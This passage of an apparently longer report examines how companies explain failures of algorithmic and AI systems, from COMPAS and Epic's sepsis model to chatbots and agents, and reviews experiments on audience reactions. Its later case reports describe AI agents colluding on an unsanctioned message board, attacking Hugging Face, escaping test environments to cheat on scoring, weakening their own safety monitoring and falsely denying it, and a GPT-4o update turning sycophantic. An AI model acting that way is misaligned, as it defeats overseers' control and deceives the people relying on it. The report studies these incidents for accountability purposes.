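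Northpointe developed COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and sold it to American courts and prison services. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. Among defendants not charged with a new crime, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

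Northpointe's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) that ProPublica had used the wrong test. They asked whether a given score meant the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. By this standard, COMPAS treated the two groups about equally, and if anything a high score slightly understated the risk for Black defendants.

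Both sets of figures come from the same data, and both are right. Chouldechova explained why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), using a formula that links four quantities:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Northpointe's defence rested on this.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag.
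- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway. ProPublica's most famous finding was about this.

In a group of N people, *p* × N reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *p* × N of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all the flags, so for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people whom the tool flags wrongly. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

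FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend (a positive predictive value, or PPV, of 0.6), and it fails to flag 40% of those who reoffend (a false negative rate, or FNR, of 0.4). The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
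|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 300 | 180 |
| People whom it flags wrongly | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

People in the first group who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the second, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless it makes every flag correct. The developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% while keeping PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%.

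In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Putting the white base rate into the formula, with the other figures for Black defendants unchanged, lowers the Black defendants' false positive rate from 45% to 27%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for much of the gap, but not all of it, because the tool also missed a larger share of white reoffenders.

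Northpointe's reply was therefore substantive rather than evasive. It specified that a score should predict equally well across groups, and outsiders could test the company's claim with ProPublica's data. There is also a good reason for this requirement. If "high risk" meant a 60% chance of reoffending for defendants of one race and 40% for those of another, a judge who knew this would have to read the scores differently by race.

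A tool can meet its specification even if the specification is the wrong one. A judge reading a score cares about its positive predictive value, the share of people flagged as high risk who go on to reoffend. A defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, the share of such people who are flagged anyway. Choosing between these measures means deciding how bad it is to detain someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime. That decision belongs to legislators and courts, and a developer has no special authority to make it.

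In its reply, Northpointe also took the measurements for granted. The data record new charges, not crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the base rates are wrong, and a score that predicts charges equally well for Black and white defendants may not predict their behaviour equally well. Equal accuracy also did not show that COMPAS was accurate enough, so even if Northpointe was right about fairness, it still had to explain why a court should buy the tool. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did after reading short descriptions of Broward County defendants.

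### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that continually scored patients' risk of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%.

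They first measured how well the score ranked patients, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They found an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation.

If the hospital had sent an alert whenever the score reached 6, which was within the range Epic recommended, the model would have sent alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts would have been for patients who developed sepsis, so doctors would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with the condition. The false positive rate, calculated with the formula from the COMPAS dispute, would have been 17%, but most alerts would still have been false because so few patients have sepsis.

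The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, and an earlier warning might have saved some of them. That is one such patient for every 38 alerts. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how long each assessment takes and whether staff keep responding after repeated false alarms.

Epic's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice, and the company objected that the study had not accounted for the tuning hospitals should do before using it. The strength of this defense depends on what a hospital can change. If it can change only the threshold, it can trade missed cases for false alarms, but the model will still rank patients just as poorly, with an AUC of 0.63. If it can retrain the model on its own patients, the ranking may improve, and the Michigan result would then describe a model that had not been fully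 set up.

Epic's reply also makes the model's specification hard to determine. If every hospital must tune the model, outsiders have no single version to test, and Epic can blame any bad result on the hospital's tuning. Amazon could give a similar answer when critics tested Rekognition at its default setting. A hospital could reasonably accept having to tune the model, but before buying it would need to know whether the advertised accuracy applied to the model as delivered or after tuning.

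In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. Epic had earlier cited this kind of tailoring in its defence, but only as something customers could do.

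## Case reports: chatbots and AI agents, where the specification is often unwritten

Robodebt's averaging rule could be written in one line, and anyone could check the department's demands against it. A chatbot, like other learned models, has no such rule, so when it gives bad advice, there may be no instruction that it followed or broke. Whether it "worked as designed" then depends on which document, if any, the speaker treats as the design.

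Companies often point to their terms of use or a disclaimer. Terms of use restrict what users may do and contain little about what the chatbot should do. A disclaimer warns that answers may be wrong. No answer can contradict that warning, so a company can cite it after any error.

Some developers also publish a standard for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets out what the company aims for when it trains and tests ChatGPT. Outsiders can use such a document to check a claim that a model behaved as designed, provided they have the version in force before the incident, the passage that applies, and a record of the conversation. If the standard prohibits inventing refund policies and a customer has a screenshot of an invented one, the company cannot say that the answer was as designed. It can still say that such answers are rare, and a list of principles doesn't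 help anyone check that.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for the two flights and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused, because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

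British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). An airline employee had already admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words" and had said the airline would look at updating it. Before the tribunal, however, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on a page the chatbot had linked to.

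Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was as responsible for its answers as for any other page. Air Canada had also not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between the price paid for the flights and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

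Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The chatbot may have been a language model that made up a rule, or a scripted program repeating an employee's badly written sentence, in which case it did work as designed. Rivers did not need to know which, because he could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy and ask whether the airline had taken reasonable care to be accurate. Customer-service chatbots are easier to judge this way than most, because the company has usually written down the right answer somewhere else.

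### Meta's written permission

Most of what people discuss with a general-purpose chatbot has no ready-made right answer, so its developer has to write guidelines. In August 2025 Reuters revealed the guidelines that Meta used for its chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the Reuters story, which Global News carried, they allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, make false medical claims and help users argue that Black people are "dumber than white people". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the guidelines.

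Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. If one of its chatbots had flirted with a child under those guidelines, Meta could truthfully have said that the chatbot behaved as designed, but that explanation would have been damning. Meta called the inclusion of the passages an error, as Senator Ed Markey noted in a letter to the company. It was therefore admitting a failure of validation, because the specification itself was wrong.

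Whether the passages were an "error" is hard to judge. The document ran to more than 200 pages, long enough for reviewers to miss a paragraph. But several departments had approved it, and another senator, Josh Hawley (2025), complained that Meta retracted the passages "only after this alarming content came to light". He demanded that the company preserve its records and hand over documents. Records of who proposed the passages, and whether anyone objected, would show whether this was an oversight or a decision.

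Markey also wrote that Meta claimed to prohibit children from using its platforms, although its guidelines repeatedly gave examples of chatbots talking to children. Meta's staff had evidently expected children to break the rule. A rule about who may use a product gives its designers no guidance on what to do when somebody breaks it.

Guidelines show what the developer was aiming for, which outsiders otherwise have to guess from samples of a chatbot's output, though they don't show how often the chatbot does what they allow. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the contents of Meta's guidelines grim, but described documents of this kind as some of the best available evidence of how such systems can be expected to behave, and wanted AI companies to be more open about them. Meta's experience, however, gives other companies a reason not to write their standards down, because a company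 with no written standard can't suffer a leak like this one, and its critics will find it harder to prove that anyone approved the behaviour. Meta later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025).

### The Raine lawsuit and the terms of use

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, about four months after his death, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI made harmful design choices, such as using technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but choosing not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

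OpenAI responded that November with a court filing and a public statement, which differ in emphasis. In the statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI offered the family its "deepest sympathies". It said that the complaint used selected parts of Raine's chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal to limit how much sensitive material became public. The statement does not mention the terms of use.

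In court, OpenAI's lawyers attributed the harm to several kinds of misuse. They also argued that Raine had broken the company's terms of use, which prohibit users from asking ChatGPT for advice about suicide or self-harm, TechSpot reports. They cited another provision under which users agree not to rely on the chatbot's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information".

OpenAI also made a separate argument about causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the filing as saying that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", and that Raine had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. This argument could succeed or fail whether or not ChatGPT worked as its designers wanted, so it is not a conformance claim.

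The terms of use are weaker support for the defence, at least as evidence about the design. They show what Raine had agreed not to ask, but not how ChatGPT was supposed to answer if he asked anyway. OpenAI had planned for such questions. In a May 2025 post about a different problem, it described testing its models' answers to questions about suicide before launch. It also says in its statement on the lawsuit that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards support. A company that tests for a use can still forbid it, but can hardly call it unforeseeable. However, the lawyers listed "unforeseeable use" as one of several alternatives joined by "and/or", and they don't have to prove every item.

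OpenAI's strongest claim about the product itself is that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. His family could accept that figure and still ask why the conversations continued as they did after so many referrals. The NTSB asked much the same question about Joshua Brown's Tesla, which continued to steer while repeatedly warning him.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded with his own claim that ChatGPT had worked as designed. According to Carrier Management, he said that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that Edelson also says OpenAI twice changed its Model Spec on discussions of self-harm. The versions in force during Raine's conversations would test both sides' claims better than the terms of use, because they cover how the model should respond. If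 Edelson is right about the changes, it matters which version anyone quotes.

After the family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT, and a feature that alerts parents when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI says a California court has since combined several mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding. Families were still pursuing their claims at the start of December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

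### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI gave a very different account of an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025, about two weeks after Raine's death, so that account does not settle his family's case.

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Its short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said "We fell short" and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company thought the problem had arisen.

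OpenAI adjusts its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

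For example, suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the signal from users' clicks gives them 4 and 9. If the clicks count for 10% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.6 to 5.4. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6. The order changes once the clicks count for more than 37.5%, but the scores from each signal stay the same, so an engineer who examined each signal separately would find nothing wrong.

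By some measures the update had met its specification. It generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI could have said that the update performed as intended and that the complaints were a matter of taste. Instead, it judged the update by its Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, and admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy before launch. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

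The written standard had not prevented the failure, because nobody had turned that part of it into a test that could stop a launch. But it made the failure hard to deny, since anyone who had read the Model Spec could see that the update departed from it.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when other measures look good, and to announce small updates and their known limitations. Its account identifies a cause and a decision, and outsiders can check its commitments against later launches. The admission was also relatively easy to make, since OpenAI could restore the old model in about a day.

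### Amazon's Kiro and "user error"

An agent can act as well as produce text, so its specification also has to cover what it may change and who must approve those changes. Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times was largely about these two points.

In the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, four people describe the outage that followed Kiro's decision to delete and re-create an environment, a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to a service that Amazon's customers use to track their cloud spending. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers in this case and an earlier one had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

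Amazon told the newspaper that both incidents were "user error, not AI error" and that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence". It said the engineer in the December incident had "broader permissions than expected". In its public rebuttal, Amazon added that the outage had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and had prompted no customer inquiries. It called the report of a second event affecting its cloud business "entirely false". GeekWire later updated *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* with a spokesperson's statement that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. Amazon's denial therefore concerned which part of the business was affected, not whether a second event had occurred.

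Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, but that doesn't mean people and agents are equally likely to cause one. Suppose that five of every 10,000 changes engineers make by hand cause an outage, compared with five of every 1,000 changes agents make. An agent's change would then be ten times as likely to cause an outage. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To show that AI's involvement was a coincidence, it would need to publish the outage rates for both kinds of change.

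The Decoder argues that the safeguards Amazon added afterwards, including staff training and mandatory peer review, fit poorly with the claim of simple user error. But companies can guard against user error too, and the harder question for Amazon is why the usual second approval had not applied. If the company had decided to treat an agent as an extension of the engineer, then the "user error" included a process design decision that the user may have had no part in.

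A second dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site. An internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. The published reporting does not establish whether the deletion removed an inconvenient cause or corrected a mistake in the draft.

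In its reply, Amazon said that none of the recent incidents had involved code written by AI and only one had involved AI tools. It said the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", but in the same post it said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. When a tool meant to advise engineers gives wrong advice and an engineer follows it, the tool has surely contributed to the incident. Amazon can still reasonably argue that its systems should have limited the damage from one engineer's mistake.

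The two sides also disagreed about what changed. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, reports that a senior vice president's email called for senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues, and that Amazon denied requiring this. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a business-school commentary, presents the new reviews as fact and praises the renewed emphasis on human oversight. A reader trying to find out what Amazon learned could therefore believe in a safeguard that Amazon says does not exist.

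### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI did not claim that its models had worked as designed. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions that week because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release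 more details* (2026).

OpenAI also let outsiders examine part of the record. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company's offices for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those later took part in the attack.

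The test was partly at fault, because its makers had unintentionally included some tasks that no agent could solve as instructed. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these tasks. This resembles the English reactor accident, in which the programmers had not considered a fault that arose at the wrong moment. The cases differ in that the reactor's computer followed its instructions exactly, while Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

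Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automated scorer worked. By contrast, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published in the week after OpenAI's announcement, summarised the company's account as saying that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the test. The difference affects the remedy, because guarding the solutions more closely would do little about unsolvable tasks or about agents that try to pass them anyway.

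In its technical report, OpenAI states that the guardrails in its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is a conformance claim about guardrails that were not in use during the incident. It may reassure customers, but it also raises the question of why OpenAI gave less protection to experiments that tested agents' ability to hack. The company's plan includes stronger security for its research systems, more monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and a central process for responding to incidents. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before publication.

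OpenAI limited the investigators' inquiry by choosing the dates and excluding both its planned fixes and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. It could also remove any non-public information, though the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models for free. They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

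A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for access and independence like the NTSB's. Even the NTSB had to rely on Tesla to decode the data from Brown's car, but Tesla could not edit the NTSB's report.

### Incidents without an explanation

OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September under its new reporting framework and has since published more. By 16 October it had described 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

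Four days later, OpenAI described two more incidents, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be a "benign" excess of persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

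A company that says it does not know the cause makes no claim about whether the system worked as designed, and leaves the investigation open. The word "benign" tends to close it, because it reassures people before anyone has established the cause. The false denial also matters to later investigators. After a crash, investigators can interview the driver and compare the answers with the car's data. An agent's account of its own actions needs at least as much checking, so the logs have to be complete and stored where the agent cannot change them.

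According to METR, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported similar incidents, in which agents left their isolated test environments to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. It wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

When outsiders found the problem, Anthropic responded more like the older companies. Before the US elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on questions about how to vote. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with 14% across all seven, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had used its developer interface. Amazon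 had similarly objected that critics of Rekognition used the wrong setting.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible and testable. The nonprofit says it got similar results on Claude's ordinary website. If so, the explanation may be true but does not account for the errors. Microsoft, whose chatbot Copilot was wrong about a quarter of the time, said it had improved its answers on elections.

### Are companies readier to say "not as designed"?

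No study has counted companies' statements about chatbot and agent failures over time, so Air Canada's denial in 2024 and OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 do not establish a trend. OpenAI's published cases come from a reporting framework that it created. If the number of cases grows, the reason could be more candour, more agents or more misbehaviour.

The same organisation sometimes gives both kinds of answer. An Air Canada employee admitted the chatbot's mistake in an email, but the airline denied liability before the tribunal. OpenAI wrote openly about GPT-4o in May 2025 and cited a teenager's breach of its terms that November. In both cases, the defensive answer came in response to a legal claim for money. Legal claims could also change what companies say about agents, since California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in November 2026.

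Companies also have less reason to say that a system worked as designed when the system is an agent. No developer wants to say that it designed a model to attack another company, and in an internal test there is no customer to blame. "Unexpected behaviour" may even be the more comfortable explanation. If Coombs is right that audiences hold organisations less responsible for technical errors than for human ones, a company will be blamed less for a model that behaved unexpectedly than for a careless employee. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also used its announcement of the break-in to argue that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do.

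Outside pressure probably matters too. Hugging Face had published its own account and reported the intrusion to the police before OpenAI came forward, so silence would have been risky. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since given outside evaluators longer-term access, which makes it harder to keep an incident private.

An admission isn't necessarily more useful than a denial. Amazon's statement about Kiro was defensive, but it identified an engineer's excessive permissions as a cause, and other companies could check their own systems for the same problem. OpenAI admitted much more when its agents weakened their own monitoring, but it could not tell anyone what to fix.

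## Experiments: how audiences react to explanations of AI failure

Coombs expects people to blame a company less for a technical error than for an employee's mistake. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by giving people news stories, mostly invented, and asking for their reactions. They mostly measured opinions of the company, which can differ from concern about the system. Someone may dislike a company but trust its product, or admire its frankness and still want an inquiry.

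### Errors by algorithms and errors by people

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which people read about a mistake by either an algorithm or a person. In a preliminary study, 403 adults read about an investment company. Those who read that it had lost customers' money rated it higher on average if a financial algorithm had made the error (4.55) than if a manager had (3.63). Those who read about the company without any error rated it about equally whether it used algorithms or employees, so a general preference for algorithms does not by itself explain the difference.

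People's behavior showed the same pattern. In one experiment, 157 people could donate up to 150 cents of their pay to the World Health Organization through a retailer whose fundraising advertisement had referred to "the Chinese Virus". They gave an average of 21 cents if algorithms had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. In another experiment, 177 students learned that a computer had lost their work. Of those told that an algorithm was to blame, 64% were willing to repeat the task, compared with 42% of those told that a person was.

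These effects are modest. In the studies that measured attitudes to a company, readers viewed it more favorably when an algorithm made the error, by about a quarter to just over half of a standard deviation. At the lower end, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would have a better opinion of the company than a randomly chosen reader of the other story about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

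Srinivasan and Abi attribute the difference to how much mind people see in whatever made the error. In their study, 251 adults read about Fiat Chrysler's recall of 4.8 million vehicles over a cruise-control defect. On seven-point scales, participants rated an algorithm lower than employees on abilities such as planning and telling right from wrong (3.65 against 4.87) and held it less responsible for the harm (4.53 against 5.11). Participants who saw less mind in the source of the error tended to hold it less responsible, and those who held it less responsible tended to think better of the carmaker. These links accounted for only part of the difference. The researchers measured every step in one sitting, so the order of the steps rests more on their theory than on the experiment.

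### Where the advantage disappears

The theory implies that people will be less forgiving when an algorithm seems more human. Srinivasan and Abi tested four ways of making an algorithm seem more human. The table shows average attitudes to the company, with higher numbers being more favorable.

| Story | People | Plain algorithm | More human-like version | Error by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment losses; the algorithm has the name Charles | 372 | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
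| Offensive posts on Twitter; the algorithm learns from data | 310 | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University admissions; the algorithm judges personality instead of test scores | 400 | 4.46 | 3.76 | 3.99 for scores, 4.28 for personality |
| Poor fashion advice; the algorithm interacts with the customer | 328 | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.37 without interaction, 3.48 with it |

In three of the four stories, people thought no better of an organization when a human-like algorithm had made the error than when a person had. In the admissions story, they thought less of a university whose human-like algorithm had misjudged applicants' personalities than of one whose staff had.

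A current chatbot usually meets all four conditions, since it has a name, learns from data, converses with users and handles questions of judgement. If the findings still hold, a company has little to gain by blaming its chatbot. But Srinivasan and Abi collected their data before most people had used such systems, and attitudes may have changed since. *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, by the marketing professor De Freitas (2025), reports partly similar reactions. Consumers judge humanised AI more harshly, and they blame a company more if it has overstated what its AI can do. They also tend to blame the AI first, and after one system fails they lose trust in others, so one company's failure can hurt its competitors.

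The experiments bear only indirectly on conformance claims, because participants read that an algorithm had made an error, which is almost the opposite of reading that it worked as designed. A conformance claim also reminds people that somebody chose the design. Srinivasan and Abi's theory therefore implies that it should attract more blame than an admitted malfunction, unless the company also points to a careless user. They did not test this, and acknowledge that they did not separate blame for the algorithm from blame for its designer or for the company that chose to use it.

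After the Fiat Chrysler story, 368 people read that the company would increase either human or technological supervision. When an algorithm had made the error, they rated the company lower if it promised human supervision (4.13) than if it promised technological supervision (4.71). Srinivasan and Abi advise marketers not to publicise human supervision after algorithmic errors, although they accept that it "may actually be effective in fixing the algorithm". A company that followed this advice might not disclose its best safeguard, which would make it harder for outsiders to check.

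### Blaming customers, with and without sympathy

*Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) studies replies that blame the public for misusing an AI system. The name for this tactic, "mirroring", comes from Prahl and Goh's study of 23 AI failures.

Researchers first showed 58 American consumers a newspaper report about a company's chatbot failure. The report gave arguments for blaming the company, its customers, the chatbot or the developer, and the readers disagreed about who was responsible.

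In the main experiment, 586 Americans read a news story about a fictitious airline's chatbot. Each version blamed one of the same four parties. Participants then read a reply from the airline, which always blamed its customers and in some versions also expressed sympathy for them. When the story had also blamed customers, the airline's reputation averaged 3.96 out of 7 without sympathy and 4.28 with it. When the story had blamed another party, the averages were 3.46 and 4.29. The paper describes its grouping of the stories inconsistently, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact comparison.

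Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that an empathetic mirroring reply can significantly reduce damage to a company's reputation, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that sympathy improves a reply that blames customers. No participant saw an apology, an admission of a malfunction or a story with no reply, so the results cannot show whether blaming customers is better than any of these.

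Real companies do combine sympathy with a defence, as Omnilert did in its statement on the Kenwood search. Such words may reassure people, but they contain no information about the cause, and a company can use them whether or not it has found the fault.

### Apologies and excuses for a biased hiring tool

In *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication*, Choi (2024) had 532 participants read that a recruiting tool at Hexxa, an invented company, favoured men. Each then read one of nine responses, which combined a denial, an excuse or an apology with no message of care, a modest one or a strong one.

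The excuse came closest to the wording "worked as designed." In it, Hexxa called the bias an "unintended consequence of the algorithm's design" and blamed outside data. An engineer might say the same tool had worked as designed, since nothing had broken. But saying so would assert that the result was intended, which Hexxa denied by calling it unintended. In the denial, Hexxa made a different kind of claim, that its recruiters had never used the tool.

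Choi found that the apology did more for Hexxa's reputation and its relationship with the public than the denial or the excuse, and that messages of care helped all three responses. However, in the apology Hexxa also promised to stop using the tool, bring in outside experts and train its recruiters. In the plain excuse it promised nothing and described gender bias as a small issue that "might happen from time to time". Participants may have responded more to the promised changes than to the expression of regret. The strong message of care had a similar problem, because it came with $2 million for diversity and ethics.

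*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked 162 people to compare apologies from chatbots that had shown bias, made something up or got a fact wrong. They generally preferred apologies that explained the error to rote or empathic ones, though preferences varied by person and context. In this study the chatbot apologised for its own error and then corrected it, which is easier than explaining why police handcuffed a pupil.

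*To justify or excuse?*, an older meta-analysis of 54 samples, found that explanations strongly affected people's sense of fairness and how they responded. Excuses, which play down responsibility, helped more than justifications, which accept responsibility but defend the act. A bare statement that a system worked as designed looks more like a justification. Adding that a driver ignored the warnings makes it more like an excuse, which may be one reason companies so often mention the user.

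### When evidence contradicts a denial

The best evidence on what happens after a false denial comes from research on trust between people. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity. People tend to treat one good performance as proof of ability and to excuse one bad one, but a single dishonest act can convince them that someone is dishonest. Kim and colleagues therefore expected an apology to work better than a denial after a failure of competence, and the reverse after an alleged failure of integrity.

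In one experiment, 200 students watched a job interview with an accountant whose former employer had accused her of filing an incorrect tax return. Some heard her accused of not knowing the rules, and others heard her accused of filing it incorrectly on purpose. She then either apologised or denied responsibility. Students who heard the accusation of ignorance rated her integrity at 5.32 out of 7 after an apology and 4.27 after a denial. Those who heard the accusation of dishonesty rated it at 2.73 after an apology and 4.39 after a denial.

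A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent. These are the average ratings after a guilty ruling:

| Accusation | Her reply | Perceived integrity | Willingness to hire her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She did not know the rules | Apology | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| She did not know the rules | Denial | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| She broke the rules on purpose | Apology | 2.63 | 4.07 |
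| She broke the rules on purpose | Denial | 2.72 | 2.82 |

Falsely denying a mistake lowered the accountant's perceived integrity by about two points, or roughly 1.5 standard deviations. When she was accused of dishonesty instead, a false denial did not lower her perceived integrity further, since it was already low, but it still made participants much less willing to hire her.

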